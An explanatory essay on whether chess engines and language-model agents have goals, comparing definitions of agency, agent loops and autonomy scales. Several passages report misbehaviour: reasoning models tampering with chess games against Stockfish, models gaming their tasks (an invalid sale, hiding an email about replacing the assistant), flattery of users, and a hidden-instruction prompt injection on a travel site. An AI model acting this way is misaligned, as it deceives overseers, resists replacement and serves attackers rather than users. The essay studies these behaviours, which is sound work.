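Many language models now write out their reasoning before answering, and each token they write becomes part of their input. This gives them a loop even though they compute each token in a fixed number of steps. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and Cakir, 2026) reconstructs the lines of play that models considered in their written reasoning about a game of four-in-a-row. The models searched less deeply than people, and the breadth of their search predicted their performance better than its depth. They sometimes wrote out long sequences of moves but failed to act on them, much as Leela's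 network discards sacrifices that it has worked out.

### What the search is about

Even if the Sokoban network does search in the full sense, the solver it has learned still deals only with boxes, walls, targets and directions, just as a solver written by a programmer would. A* also searches when it plans a route, and people do not infer from this that it cares where the driver is going.

The Sokoban network also acts, since it keeps pushing boxes until they are on their targets. That makes it an environment optimiser within the game, but like the corridor robot, it would still be one if it had learned only reflexes.

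Search makes a difference in unfamiliar situations. Bush and colleagues show the network forming plans in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appear partway through. If training had given the network the wrong goal, it could pursue that goal competently in new levels, where a network with only learned habits might fail. This risk is a good reason to look for internal search, and it is why Hubinger and colleagues worry about trained optimisers.

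However, this flexibility is limited because the rules the network learned for how boxes move are fixed in its parameters. If a push started moving a box two squares instead of one, the network would presumably keep planning by the old rule until somebody retrained it. Learned search therefore does not necessarily overturn Kenton and colleagues' view that a frozen policy is usually not an agent.

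To find out whether a network's objective extends beyond its domain, researchers have to examine what the network can represent and what its search favours. Leela's policy network can represent only chess positions and moves, so its objective can't extend beyond chess. A language model can represent bank accounts, people and computers, including the one it runs on, so researchers would still have to discover what it was searching for if they found a powerful search inside it. Hanna and Ameisen's experiments identify planned words such as "accountant", but a model can plan a word without having any goal for what happens after somebody reads it.

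## Does a chess engine want to win?

Chess players often say that Stockfish "wants" a knight on a certain square or is "trying" to win a pawn. Few would call it an agent, either because they think it has no goals or because its goal concerns only the game. Many philosophers think an agent needs something more than a goal, such as intentions of its own or the ability to learn.

### What an engine never does

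*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on an online forum, lists things that a program trying to win might do but chess engines never do. They don't look for more games to win. They don't bait weak opponents into mistakes or try to frustrate human opponents. If an opponent makes an illegal move, an engine doesn't insist that it has won or make an illegal move of its own. After training, it gets no reward for winning and no feedback when it loses.

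The lack of a reward shows very little about whether Stockfish wants to win, because it compares positions by their scores on every turn whether or not anybody rewards it. People also want things that nobody rewards them for. An engine that sets no traps may simply be aiming to win against the best possible defence, since under minimax a trap that the best reply would avoid adds nothing to a move's score. Baiting an opponent only means choosing among legal moves, so a programmer could add a bonus for traps to the score without giving the engine any new moves.

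The engine's failure to look for more games is more revealing, and it leads to the post's main argument. The post accepts that an engine maximises winning, or something close to it, when it chooses among legal moves. But many objectives that rank legal moves the same way differ on everything else, and only a few of them would look like "trying to win" in the wider world. Nothing about training on chess positions would steer a program towards one of those few.

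Suppose a chess engine would beat a beginner 95% of the time. It is playing its only game of the day on a website and has three legal moves. Objective A is its chance of winning this game on the board. Objective B is the expected number of wins that the website will record for it today.

| Option | Objective A | Objective B |
|---|---|---|
| Move the rook | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Move the knight | 0.45 | 0.45 |
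| Push a pawn | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cut off the opponent's connection, so that they forfeit | 0 | 1 |
| Resign and challenge ten beginners | 0 | 9.5 |

If the engine can only make legal moves, both objectives favour the rook move. They would also favour the same move in every other position, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the engine play. If the last two options become available, objective A still favours the rook move, while objective B favours resigning and looking for beginners.

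Stockfish's score does not distinguish between these objectives, because it is a function of chess positions. "Resign and challenge ten beginners" is not a chess position, so the function does not assign it a value. The post argues that any part of a trained chess network that dealt with the outside world would be wasted, because it would not help the network choose chess moves.

This is a good argument that an engine has no goals concerning anything beyond the board, but the stronger claim in the post's title does not follow. A dog that wants to eat may still ignore a tin of dog food because it doesn't recognise the tin as food. Similarly, the fact that an engine ignores options it cannot represent is no evidence about whether it is trying to win.

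In the discussion below the post, its writer says that the engine passes over these options "not for a lack of intelligence", so "trying to win" is a poor predictor of what it does in the real world. The writer calls a system goal-oriented only if its utility function, the score it acts as if it were maximising, has a simple description. By this definition, an engine is goal-oriented if we consider only legal moves, but not if we consider everything that might help it win. The definition is reasonable, but it makes the answer depend on which actions we count, which may include actions the engine cannot take.

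### A goal the size of a chessboard

The post responded to *The Problem*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. MIRI was formerly called the Singularity Institute, the organisation Karnofsky criticised. *The Problem* uses Stockfish to show that a machine can pursue a goal without human-like desires or emotions. By its definition, a system exhibits goal-oriented behaviour if it "persistently modifies the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome".

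MIRI gives several reasons for thinking that Stockfish wants to win. It never goes easy on an opponent out of mercy or fairness. If something blocks its plan, it immediately finds another. It also anticipates obstacles and prepares for them well in advance.

The lack of mercy is weak evidence that an engine wants to win, since a pocket calculator has no mercy either. The ability to find another plan is much better evidence, because it lets Stockfish recover from disturbances as Flint's optimising systems do. The claim about planning ahead needs qualifying, because an engine starts a new search on every turn. Its objective is the main thing that lasts from one move to the next.

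*Chess bots do not have goals* criticises MIRI's *The Problem* for using the word "goal" some 80 times without defining it. This is only partly fair, since MIRI does define goal-oriented behaviour. But the definition is so broad that a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees all winter, even when people open the windows, arguably meets it as well as Stockfish does.

One reader explained that the comparison with Stockfish was meant to show that a superintelligence would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is on the board, and that nobody was suggesting Stockfish might become a superintelligence. The writer suspected that Yudkowsky and others did believe that even a chess engine would become dangerous with enough optimisation. A MIRI employee who had worked on *The Problem* replied that they had never heard anyone express this belief. The employee wrote that chess systems are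 safe because they can take only a very small range of actions, "not because they aren't pursuing goals".

The employee reasons that people don't need to know what a program wants if they can check everything it can do. Someone who spent three seconds on each of AlphaZero's 4,672 possible moves could confirm in about four hours that none of them hurts anybody. Nobody could do this for everything a language model might write.

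The writer answered that the narrowness of the training matters, not the number of outputs. On this view, a language model could learn to play chess very well without acquiring a "desire to win" in the rest of its behaviour, because its training would not have rewarded one. This may be right, but the employee was explaining why engines are safe, and a short list of outputs makes safety easy to check whatever a program's motives are. A short list doesn't guarantee that the program is safe. A missile launcher might have only two outputs, and a quick check would show that one of them is extremely dangerous.

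A list of an engine's moves may also leave out some of its effects. A game-tree search can use a great deal of memory, and when a computer runs out, its operating system may shut down other programs to free some. Imagine a network that controls how widely its own search spreads. If it happened to search so widely early in a game that the operating system shut down other programs, it would have more memory for the rest of the game and might play better. Training could then reinforce this wide early search, even though the network contained no representation of other programs. A fixed limit on memory would prevent this, but the thought experiment shows that a program can affect things outside its official outputs. It gives no reason to think that the engine cares about those things.

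Both sides therefore expect Stockfish to choose the legal moves most likely to win and to do nothing else. They disagree about more general systems. MIRI claims that solving problems over a long period is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior", because a system can finish a long task in a surprising world only if it keeps returning to the task after setbacks. The post argues that some very useful systems, such as programs that prove theorems, need not have a simple goal outside their own domain. The employee guessed that the vast majority of theorem provers are safe, even under heavy optimisation, but said that the details of how one is built matter a lot.

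Chess cannot settle this disagreement. The employee described the chess example as an existence proof, aimed at people who say that AI will never outdo humans at thinking or stick to one goal for long. Stockfish refutes both claims, but only in a game with fixed rules and an objective that somebody wrote down in advance. It is therefore little evidence of what training would produce in a system that deals with the world at large.

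### Everything maximises something

Rohin Shah explains in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* why showing that Stockfish's moves maximise a utility function would not prove that it has a goal.

Shah, an AI safety researcher, was responding to "coherence arguments", which people have used to predict that advanced AI will pursue goals. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. Starting with tea, they will pay to swap it for juice, then for coffee, then for tea again, ending up with the same drink and three pence less. With some further assumptions about gambles, anyone who wants to avoid all such losses must act as if they gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and maximised the average. A highly intelligent machine should not make losses that people can spot, so it should look like a maximiser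 of expected utility. Many people believe that such maximisers are dangerous.

Shah objects that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. For any system, one can define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Here h is everything that has happened so far. This function applies the brick's objective function to decisions. A chess program that always plays the first legal move in alphabetical order gets 1 for every move, so it scores 40 after 40 moves, and any program that chose differently would score less. It maximises this function perfectly, even though it would lose to almost anyone.

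The alphabetical program and Stockfish both maximise functions of this kind, so finding such a function doesn't show whether either of them wants to win. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* argues that coherence arguments exclude no behaviour, so they don't exclude behaviour without a goal.

A more useful conclusion requires limiting what the utility can depend on. Suppose it can depend only on the result of the game, and that some results are better than others. The alphabetical program no longer qualifies, because it will sometimes miss a checkmate and sometimes deliver one by accident, which fits neither a desire to win nor a desire to lose. Stockfish's play fits a desire to win very well, apart from occasional mistakes. But the limit is an extra assumption that needs justifying. The best justification for Stockfish is Dennett's, that "it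 is trying to win" helps people predict its moves, whereas Shah's function amounts to a list of everything the program would do.

Responses to Shah's essay mostly accept its logic but dispute its importance. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) says he is broadly right but that the issue is more complex than he suggests. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches, which also maximises some utility function. It argues that coherence arguments still describe a pressure towards pursuing goals, even if they don't make goals logically necessary.

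Another response is that Shah overlooks how people make AI systems. A program could in theory prefer going round in circles, but a training process that scores results would penalise this behaviour and remove the preference. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to aim at results. However, it relies on a fact about training, and Shah was arguing only against inferring goals from intelligence alone. He left the separate argument that people are particularly likely to build goal-directed systems for another essay.

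AlphaZero plays for good results because its training rewarded them, and no theorem is needed to show this. But the training consisted entirely of legal moves in games already under way, so it gave AlphaZero no preference about whether to start another game. An argument from training can therefore show that AlphaZero aims to win on the board, but it does not support objective B over objective A.

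### Six features of an agent

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks that utility functions, Dennett's intentional stance and Hubinger and colleagues' definition all fail to capture what it means for a system to have goals of its own, as distinct from goals it was designed or selected to achieve. Insects, for example, build complex societies by following instincts and don't need to understand what the instincts are for. Ngo thought the same was probably true of the programs that had learned to play complicated video games.

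He proposes six features of goal-directed systems, each a matter of degree. He says a calculator probably has none of them, and a satellite navigator may be slightly consequentialist because it reroutes drivers around congestion. He does not score a chess engine, but his descriptions are clear enough to apply to one.

| Feature | What it involves | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | None. Its model contains pieces and rules, but no computer or program |
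| Planning | Considering many possible sequences of actions, including long ones | Very high, within chess |
| Consequentialism | Judging plans by the value of their outcomes | High, though it mostly scores unfinished positions |
| Scale | Taking account of effects that are far away or far in the future | Almost none. Nothing counts after the game ends |
| Coherence | Working as a whole towards the plan it judges best | High. It plays the move that its search ranks first |
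| Flexibility | Adapting its plans as circumstances change | High on the board, but it can't adapt to new rules until somebody changes its code |

Leela's policy network would score lower than Stockfish for coherence, because it sometimes works out the best move and then plays a different one.

Stockfish does well on four of the six features, which sets it apart from a calculator. It almost entirely lacks the other two, self-awareness and scale, which are the most relevant to the dangers MIRI describes. MIRI argues that power and resources help with most goals, and that a capable system will treat being switched off as an obstacle because it can hardly achieve its goal once it is off. Ngo points out that this kind of argument applies only to agents whose goals are large enough to benefit from things like power and resources.

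Stockfish would play better on a more powerful computer, but to prefer moves that got it one, it would need to represent itself as a program running on a computer. It has no such representation, so it has no more reason to resist being switched off than the simplex method does.

This also helps explain why the claim that engines have no goals sounds right to many people. People who say that somebody wants to win usually assume that the person knows they are playing and expects to be around to enjoy the victory. Neither is true of Stockfish. On this reading, both sides in the forum discussion describe the program accurately but disagree about how many of Ngo's features the word "goal" implies.

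Ngo describes his list as a starting point that is neither precise nor complete. He argues that these abilities have to develop in training and won't appear merely because a system is intelligent. The history of chess engines so far fits this argument. They have become much stronger since Deep Blue without becoming any more self-aware, as one would expect if self-awareness doesn't help to choose chess moves.

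### Intentions, learning and borrowed purposes

Philosophers have proposed standards for agency that have little to do with how well a system plans. Ranisch and Salloch (2026) describe several in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*. On what they call a standard definition, agency is the capacity to act intentionally, and philosophers often explain an intentional action as one caused by the agent's mental states.

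Whether an engine acts intentionally then depends on what a mental state is. If a desire is any internal state that combines with information about the world to select an action, Stockfish's score would be a very simple desire, because it combines with the engine's model of the board to select a move. A high score would then be Stockfish's reason for playing the move. If a desire has to be felt, there is no evidence that Stockfish has any. Ranisch and Salloch note that philosophers still disagree about whether agency requires consciousness, so no answer is likely to satisfy everyone.

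The philosopher Leonard Dung gives each system an "agency profile" instead of a yes-or-no answer. According to Ranisch and Salloch, the profile covers goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Intentionality here means the ability to act for reasons, which some writers attribute to machines without assuming that they have mental states. Autonomy means working without outside intervention. A chess engine would show a great deal of planning but only partial autonomy. It finds its moves without help, but somebody has to supply each position.

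Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders instead list three requirements: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, which involves learning. Stockfish interacts with its opponent through their moves, but it doesn't learn from its games, so it could lose to the same idea twice. AlphaZero learned during training, but a finished copy doesn't learn. This standard therefore excludes most chess engines, just as Kenton and colleagues' test excludes most frozen policies. It seems too strict as an account of wanting, because some people with severe amnesia can hardly form new memories but still want things, such as food.

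Perhaps the most common view is that a machine cannot be an agent because its purposes belong to somebody else. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, says that agency implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision, and responsibility. He argues that AI systems have none of these in a meaningful sense, since people set the systems' "intentions" and the systems behave deterministically except where developers have added randomness.

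A chess engine meets part of this standard. It represents the position internally and compares many alternatives before it moves. A goal that comes from outside might also still be a system's own. Evolution gave people hunger, yet they really want to eat, and some employees care deeply about the targets their managers give them.

A more convincing version of the argument is that an employee can ask whether a target is worth meeting and refuse to meet it, while Stockfish cannot ask whether winning is worthwhile because it has nothing to compare it with. But people have only some of this freedom. Few parents could decide to stop caring about their children, and hardly any would want to be able to. If agency includes the ability to choose one's goals, people have that ability to a limited degree and Stockfish does not have it at all.

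Rehak has a practical reason for his strict standard. He thinks that calling software an agent distracts from the companies and authorities that build it and use it for their own purposes. Chess players already distinguish the software from the person using it. When a player cheats with an engine in a tournament, the organisers ban the player, and nobody blames the engine. By Rehak's standard, a chess engine is clearly not an agent, and searching more moves ahead would not make it one.

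### Language models that play Stockfish

One commenter on *Chess bots do not have goals* compares AlphaGo with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. AlphaGo learns almost nothing about its opponent from their moves, while GPT-4o somehow learned to get its users' approval by flattering them. A language model can represent the opponent, the website and the computer, as well as the board. If it also has access to some of these, options like the last two in the table become real.

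In 2025, the AI safety group Palisade Research published an experiment of this kind, in which language-model agents played against Stockfish. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, interfered with the game itself in a substantial fraction of trials when facing defeat. These models included OpenAI's o1-preview and o3, and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lack this kind of reasoning, tried something similar only after an explicit hint that normal play would not succeed.

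Stockfish played chess far better than the language models in these games, but it could only move pieces, while they had many more options. Both sides in the forum dispute could have predicted this difference, because both accept that an engine's skill is limited to its domain.

It is less clear whether the language models wanted to win. Their behaviour fits objective B, which counts wins on the record, better than objective A. But a person had given them the task, and they may have misunderstood that person by taking "win" too literally. The same models would presumably try to lose if asked. Any goal they had came from their instructions and may have ended with the task.

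Chess is also only one artificial setting. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests language models in eight settings for "specification gaming", taking an action that scores well but that the developers or users did not intend. In one setting, the model handles sales records and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, it decides which emails a user should read, and one email suggests replacing the user's email assistant, which is the model itself. The paper measures how much more often the model hides this email than a similar one about a different assistant.

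Every leading model tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Telling a model not to exploit a particular feature of its task substantially reduced the gaming but did not eliminate it. Most of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also have evidence on whether what a system learns in one domain carries over to others, which the chess post's writer doubted. They compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, including mathematics and coding. The second model gamed its tasks more often than the first in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43%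 in the others, so the effect was still present outside coding but much weaker.

The researchers point out a flaw in the comparison. The models without this training sometimes made too little progress on the harder tasks to have a chance of gaming them, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability. Some of the models with it had also trained on a wider range of tasks.

The researchers then varied how much reasoning a model could do before it acted. More reasoning might reduce specification gaming if gaming is a kind of reflex, or increase it if the model works out that gaming would help it succeed. All six models gamed their tasks more often at the high reasoning setting than at the low one, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Yet the two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates when they did no reasoning.

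## What turns a search engine or a language model into an agent?

The language models that interfered with their games against Stockfish could do so only because someone had connected them to a computer. The software around a language model determines what the model can read and what effects its output has. A web search engine, a language model with search and a browsing agent each handle the request "Get me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday" differently, which shows what this software adds.

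### Booking a flight in three ways

A web search engine mostly matches the words in the request. It might return an airline's website, a fare comparison site, and an article about the cheapest month to visit Portugal. The person opens the comparison site, enters London, Lisbon and 9 October, reads the fares, picks one and pays. The comparison site looks for the lowest fare, but only after the person has turned the request into two airports and a date.

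A language model that answers from search results takes over some of this work. Given today's date, it works out which Friday the person means and writes a query such as "London to Lisbon flights 9 October". The software runs the query and returns the results. If these cover only Gatwick, the model may search again for Stansted. It then tells the person which fare is cheapest, but the person still has to buy the ticket.

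A browsing agent goes to an airline's website, fills in the passenger's name and pays. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes an early example, OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which could order groceries and book flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser.

| Part of the job | Web search engine | Language model with search | Browsing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the date and airports | Person | Model | Model |
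| Choosing what to search for | Person | Model | Model |
| Comparing the fares | Person, or a comparison site | Model | Model |
| Buying the ticket | Person | Person | Model |
| Checking that the booking went through | Person | Person | Model |

The request doesn't specify whether "get me" means "find me" or "buy me", or whether the cheapest fare is acceptable if it excludes luggage or refunds. These gaps hardly matter with a search engine, because the person fills them in along the way, but a browsing agent has to guess or ask. Kolt illustrates the same problem with the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The instruction doesn't specify which websites the agent may use, when it should ask for consent, or whether it may delegate work to others.

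### The agent loop

To turn a language model into an agent, a programmer writes a program around it, often called a scaffold or harness. This program offers the model a set of tools, which are functions that it can run on the model's behalf, such as "search the web" or "click this button". It then repeats a loop:

1. The program sends the model the task, a description of each tool and a record of everything that has happened so far.
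2. The model writes either a tool call, which names a tool and its inputs, or a final answer.
3. If the model has written a tool call, the program runs the tool and adds the call and its result, called an observation, to the record.
4. If the model has written a final answer, or the run has reached a limit on time, steps or cost, the program stops. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

The model's part in this is:

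next action = M(task, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ, oₜ)

where M is the model, a₁ to aₜ are its actions so far and o₁ to oₜ are the observations that followed them. This is a policy in the textbook sense, since it maps a history to an action. In practice the model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same history can lead to different actions.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, count ReAct, a 2023 method, among the technical milestones that led to current agents. ReAct alternates actions with written reasoning, so the record includes the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

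For the flight to Lisbon, the loop might run like this:

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for fares from London on 9 October | £38 from Stansted, £52 from Gatwick |
| 2 | Open the £38 fare | A cabin bag costs £30 extra |
| 3 | Look up the user's past bookings | The user always takes a cabin bag |
| 4 | Open the £52 fare | The price includes a cabin bag |
| 5 | Enter the user's details and pay | The page fails to load |
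| 6 | Check the user's email | The airline has confirmed the booking |
| 7 | Give a final answer: booked for £52 | |

A fixed script that always bought the first fare on the list would have cost the user £68. The agent chooses the other flight because the observations at steps 2 to 4 become part of the input to its later decisions.

The agent uses two kinds of memory. One is the record of the current task, which includes the attempt to pay at step 5. Without this record, the agent might pay again and buy a second ticket. The other is storage that outlasts the task, where the agent uses a tool to look up past bookings. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so long tasks need summaries or saved notes.

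The booking agent's stopping rule is also less exact than a search algorithm's. With suitable estimates, A* stops only when it has found the shortest route, while the booking agent stops when the model writes that it has finished. The agent could stop at step 5 and report a booking that never went through, or keep looking for a cheaper fare until it reaches its limit.

Language Log's *What makes an AI system an agent?* quotes a five-step version of the loop by Antonio Gulli of Google: receive a goal, gather information, make a plan, act, and learn from the outcome to improve. The basic loop doesn't include the last step, so an agent that books the wrong flight today could make the same mistake next week unless the software saves a note about it or somebody retrains the model.

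The loop doesn't require a search for the best action either. At each step the model may write the next action without comparing it with others. In Demski's terms the agent is a controller, because it acts in sequence and may be unable to undo a purchase. In the example, only the comparison site clearly runs a procedure to find a minimum, and few people would call it an agent.

### What can go wrong in a loop

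Small error rates add up over many steps. In Benthall and Clark's example, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time gets four steps in a row right only 66% of the time. Over the seven steps of the Lisbon booking, the figure falls to 48%.

This calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the task. But an agent can sometimes notice its mistakes from what it observes, as it does when it checks the email after a failed page. If the agent caught and corrected half of its errors, it would get each step right 95% of the time and complete all seven 70% of the time. Mistakes that it cannot reverse, such as paying for the wrong date, would still ruin the task.

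The loop also creates a problem that a search engine doesn't have in the same form, because the model receives the user's instructions and the text of web pages in a single record. Liu and colleagues describe indirect prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in a page or document and an AI system that reads it carries them out. A dishonest travel site could hide an instruction for agents to choose its most expensive fare. A browsing agent might then buy the ticket, whereas a language model that only writes answers might just recommend it.

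### From web search to browser agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 agents that were on the market at the end of 2025, based on public documentation from their developers and correspondence with them. It separates the web search features of ChatGPT and Claude from browser agents such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, because the search features mainly retrieve and summarise information. OpenAI therefore offers both the second and the third kind of system in the Lisbon example. Staufer and colleagues consider browser agents riskier because these can run in the background, start when a particular event occurs, and make transactions directly.

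Five of the 30 systems are browser agents. Another 12 are chat applications with tools, including Claude Code, which works through a computer's command line. The remaining 13 are platforms that businesses use to automate their own procedures.

The index grades autonomy on a scale that defines each level by the user's role. The examples here apply it to the flight:

| Level | User's role | Booking the flight |
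|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user tells the agent which page to open and what to enter |
| L2 | Collaborator | The user chooses the fare and the agent fills in the form |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks whether the user needs a bag |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only for approval to pay |
| L5 | Observer | The user can watch, but the agent does everything |

The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page puts browser agents at L4 to L5, where the user has few chances to intervene once a task has started. These levels describe how a user and a program work together, as Karnofsky's term "tool" does. If a developer removed the step where the user approves a payment, the same model would move from L4 to L5.

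Even an agent at L5 usually needs something to start it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) points out that current agents can revise their plans and check their progress, but mostly start in response to a request, a schedule or another outside event. Ferreira is interested in assistants that would decide for themselves whether a situation calls for action. Such an assistant might see an invitation to a wedding in Lisbon and offer to book a flight, or judge that it is a bad time to interrupt.

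Ferreira doesn't require this ability for agency. He counts a program that writes code for a developer as an agent acting on someone's behalf, and he classes a game-playing agent that trains against itself as "autonomous" because nobody has authorised it to act for them. His theory is untested, but the second example shows that a program can be autonomous in his sense even if all it can do is play Go.

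### Agency as a matter of degree

Current graded definitions largely go back to two papers from 2023. According to Benthall and Clark, Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI grade a system's "agenticness" in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* by how complex its goals and surroundings are, how well it adapts and how little supervision it needs. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan and colleagues use four characteristics, which the AI Agent Index lists as underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Underspecification means a system can pursue a goal without instructions on how to reach it, and directness of impact means it can affect the world without a person in between. The browsing agent has more of both than a search engine.

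Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give each system a profile instead of a single score. They rate four dimensions from 0 to 5:

- autonomy, the ability to act without outside direction
- efficacy, the ability to perceive and affect an environment, which counts for more when the environment matters more to people
- goal complexity, which rises when a system has to divide a goal into parts and balance them against each other
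- generality, the range of tasks a system can do

They apply the scheme to four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

*Nature* published a paper on these four dimensions in August 2026, which Situational Intelligence's *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026) summarises.

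The profiles help explain why people hesitate to call AlphaGo an agent. It scores as high for autonomy as Claude with tools because it chooses its own moves, but it has the lowest score in the table on every other dimension. People who say narrow systems aren't agents may be thinking of generality and efficacy, while those who disagree may be thinking of autonomy.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also describe how extra software changes a system's profile. Tools let the system affect more, and memory lets it carry out plans that take longer. They think access to outside information can also increase goal complexity, because the system no longer depends only on what it learned in training. So two products built on the same language model can have quite different profiles.

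Some of the ratings are debatable. The efficacy scale distinguishes three kinds of environment: simulated (such as a game), "mediated" (which a system can influence only through people) and physical. ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher than AlphaGo because people may act on its answers. By the same reasoning, a route planner would also score higher than AlphaGo, although it only suggests routes. A browsing agent fits none of the three environments well, because it can spend real money without acting through a person or touching a physical object.

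*What Is an Agent?* (2025), by Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, uses a checklist of six requirements, which Liu and colleagues explain and adapt. A system has "minimal agency" if it has a goal, perceives its environment and can act on it. To be an "agentic system", it must also repeat this cycle, adapt to feedback and have a condition for stopping. The booking agent meets all six. A thermostat meets the first three and repeats its cycle, but it has no condition for stopping, so it would have only minimal agency.

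*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) focuses more on how a system predicts the results of its actions. At the lowest level, a system has learned only which things tend to occur together. At higher levels, it can predict what an action would change, and then what would have happened if it had acted differently. Adaptation also has levels, ranging from adjusting to the current context to changing the system's own parameters. An agent that switches to the £52 fare after reading about the baggage charge has adapted only to its context.

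The AI Agent Index sets the highest bar, because a system must meet four requirements to qualify. Staufer and colleagues require:

- at least intermediate autonomy
- the ability to pursue a high-level goal, with at least three tool calls in a row without help
- the ability to choose tools and make changes on a computer
- enough generality to handle vague instructions and new tasks

A chess engine could not qualify, however well it played. Staufer and colleagues are selecting systems likely to have a large effect on the economy and science, and say they are not proposing a new definition of agency. Their exclusion of narrow systems is therefore a choice about what to study. They also say that words such as "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computation and do not imply that the systems have intentions.

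### Is a single query enough?

These definitions disagree about a language model that runs one search for Lisbon fares, writes an answer and stops.

| Definition | Is it an agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes | It receives input and displays output |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Yes, to a moderate degree | They include even a chatbot without tools |
| Bommarito and co-authors | Only if displaying an answer counts as acting | Minimal agency requires an effect on the environment |
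| Liu and colleagues | Yes, minimally | They don't require question-answering assistants to act |
| Staufer and colleagues | No | It makes one tool call and cannot change anything |

Liu and colleagues use Bommarito's checklist but reach a different result. Their software skips the question about action for "knowledge assistants", on the grounds that these do not act on their environment, and still classifies them as having minimal agency if they have a goal and perceive something. This may be convenient for a company that wants to assess all its AI products with one form, but it leaves out action, the property that most clearly separates a system that answers a question from one that makes a booking.

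Writers who follow Shavit and colleagues disagree in a similar way. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) treats agency as a matter of degree, yet says that ChatGPT alone would not count as agentic. It would count, for example, a system that carries out a whole literature review by finding papers, filtering them and summarising the results. Benthall and Clark argue that chatbots already meet a classic definition of an agent, because developers train them to produce responses that users approve of.

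Companies add to the confusion about what "agent" means. The programmer Simon Willison calls OpenAI the biggest source of it he knows of. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) collects vendors' definitions. In one, Microsoft contrasts agents with "standalone" language models and lists tools, perception and memory among an agent's features. A chatbot with a search tool and a record of earlier conversations could meet that description even if it couldn't buy anything.

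Most of the disagreement is about whether showing somebody an answer counts as acting, a question that also divided Karnofsky and Yudkowsky. Some of it is about where to draw a line on a continuous scale. Nothing important changes between a second tool call and a third, so that part of the index's test is a practical cut-off. The ability to make changes is a better dividing line, because somebody may have to undo what the system did.

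Each of the three systems in the Lisbon example does everything the previous one does and something more, so any sensible graded definition of an agent will rank them in the same order, whatever its threshold for counting as one. AlphaGo and a chatbot can't be ranked this way, because AlphaGo is more autonomous and the chatbot is more general.

### Measuring the length of a task

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that researchers could estimate goal complexity from the length of the tasks a system completes, compared with the effort people need for similar tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon". A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

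METR gives a model many tasks of known length and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is one hour and b is 1. The model then has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, a 50% chance with a one-hour task and a 20% chance with a four-hour task. A person who wanted a task done reliably would therefore have to choose one much shorter than the time horizon.

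METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, but METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

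A time horizon also depends on which tasks the researchers choose, and it measures how difficult tasks are for people rather than how agentic a system is. A large linear program might take a person years to solve, yet a solver finishes it in one call without receiving feedback along the way. Completing long tasks is evidence of agency only if they require a system to act, observe the results and adjust.

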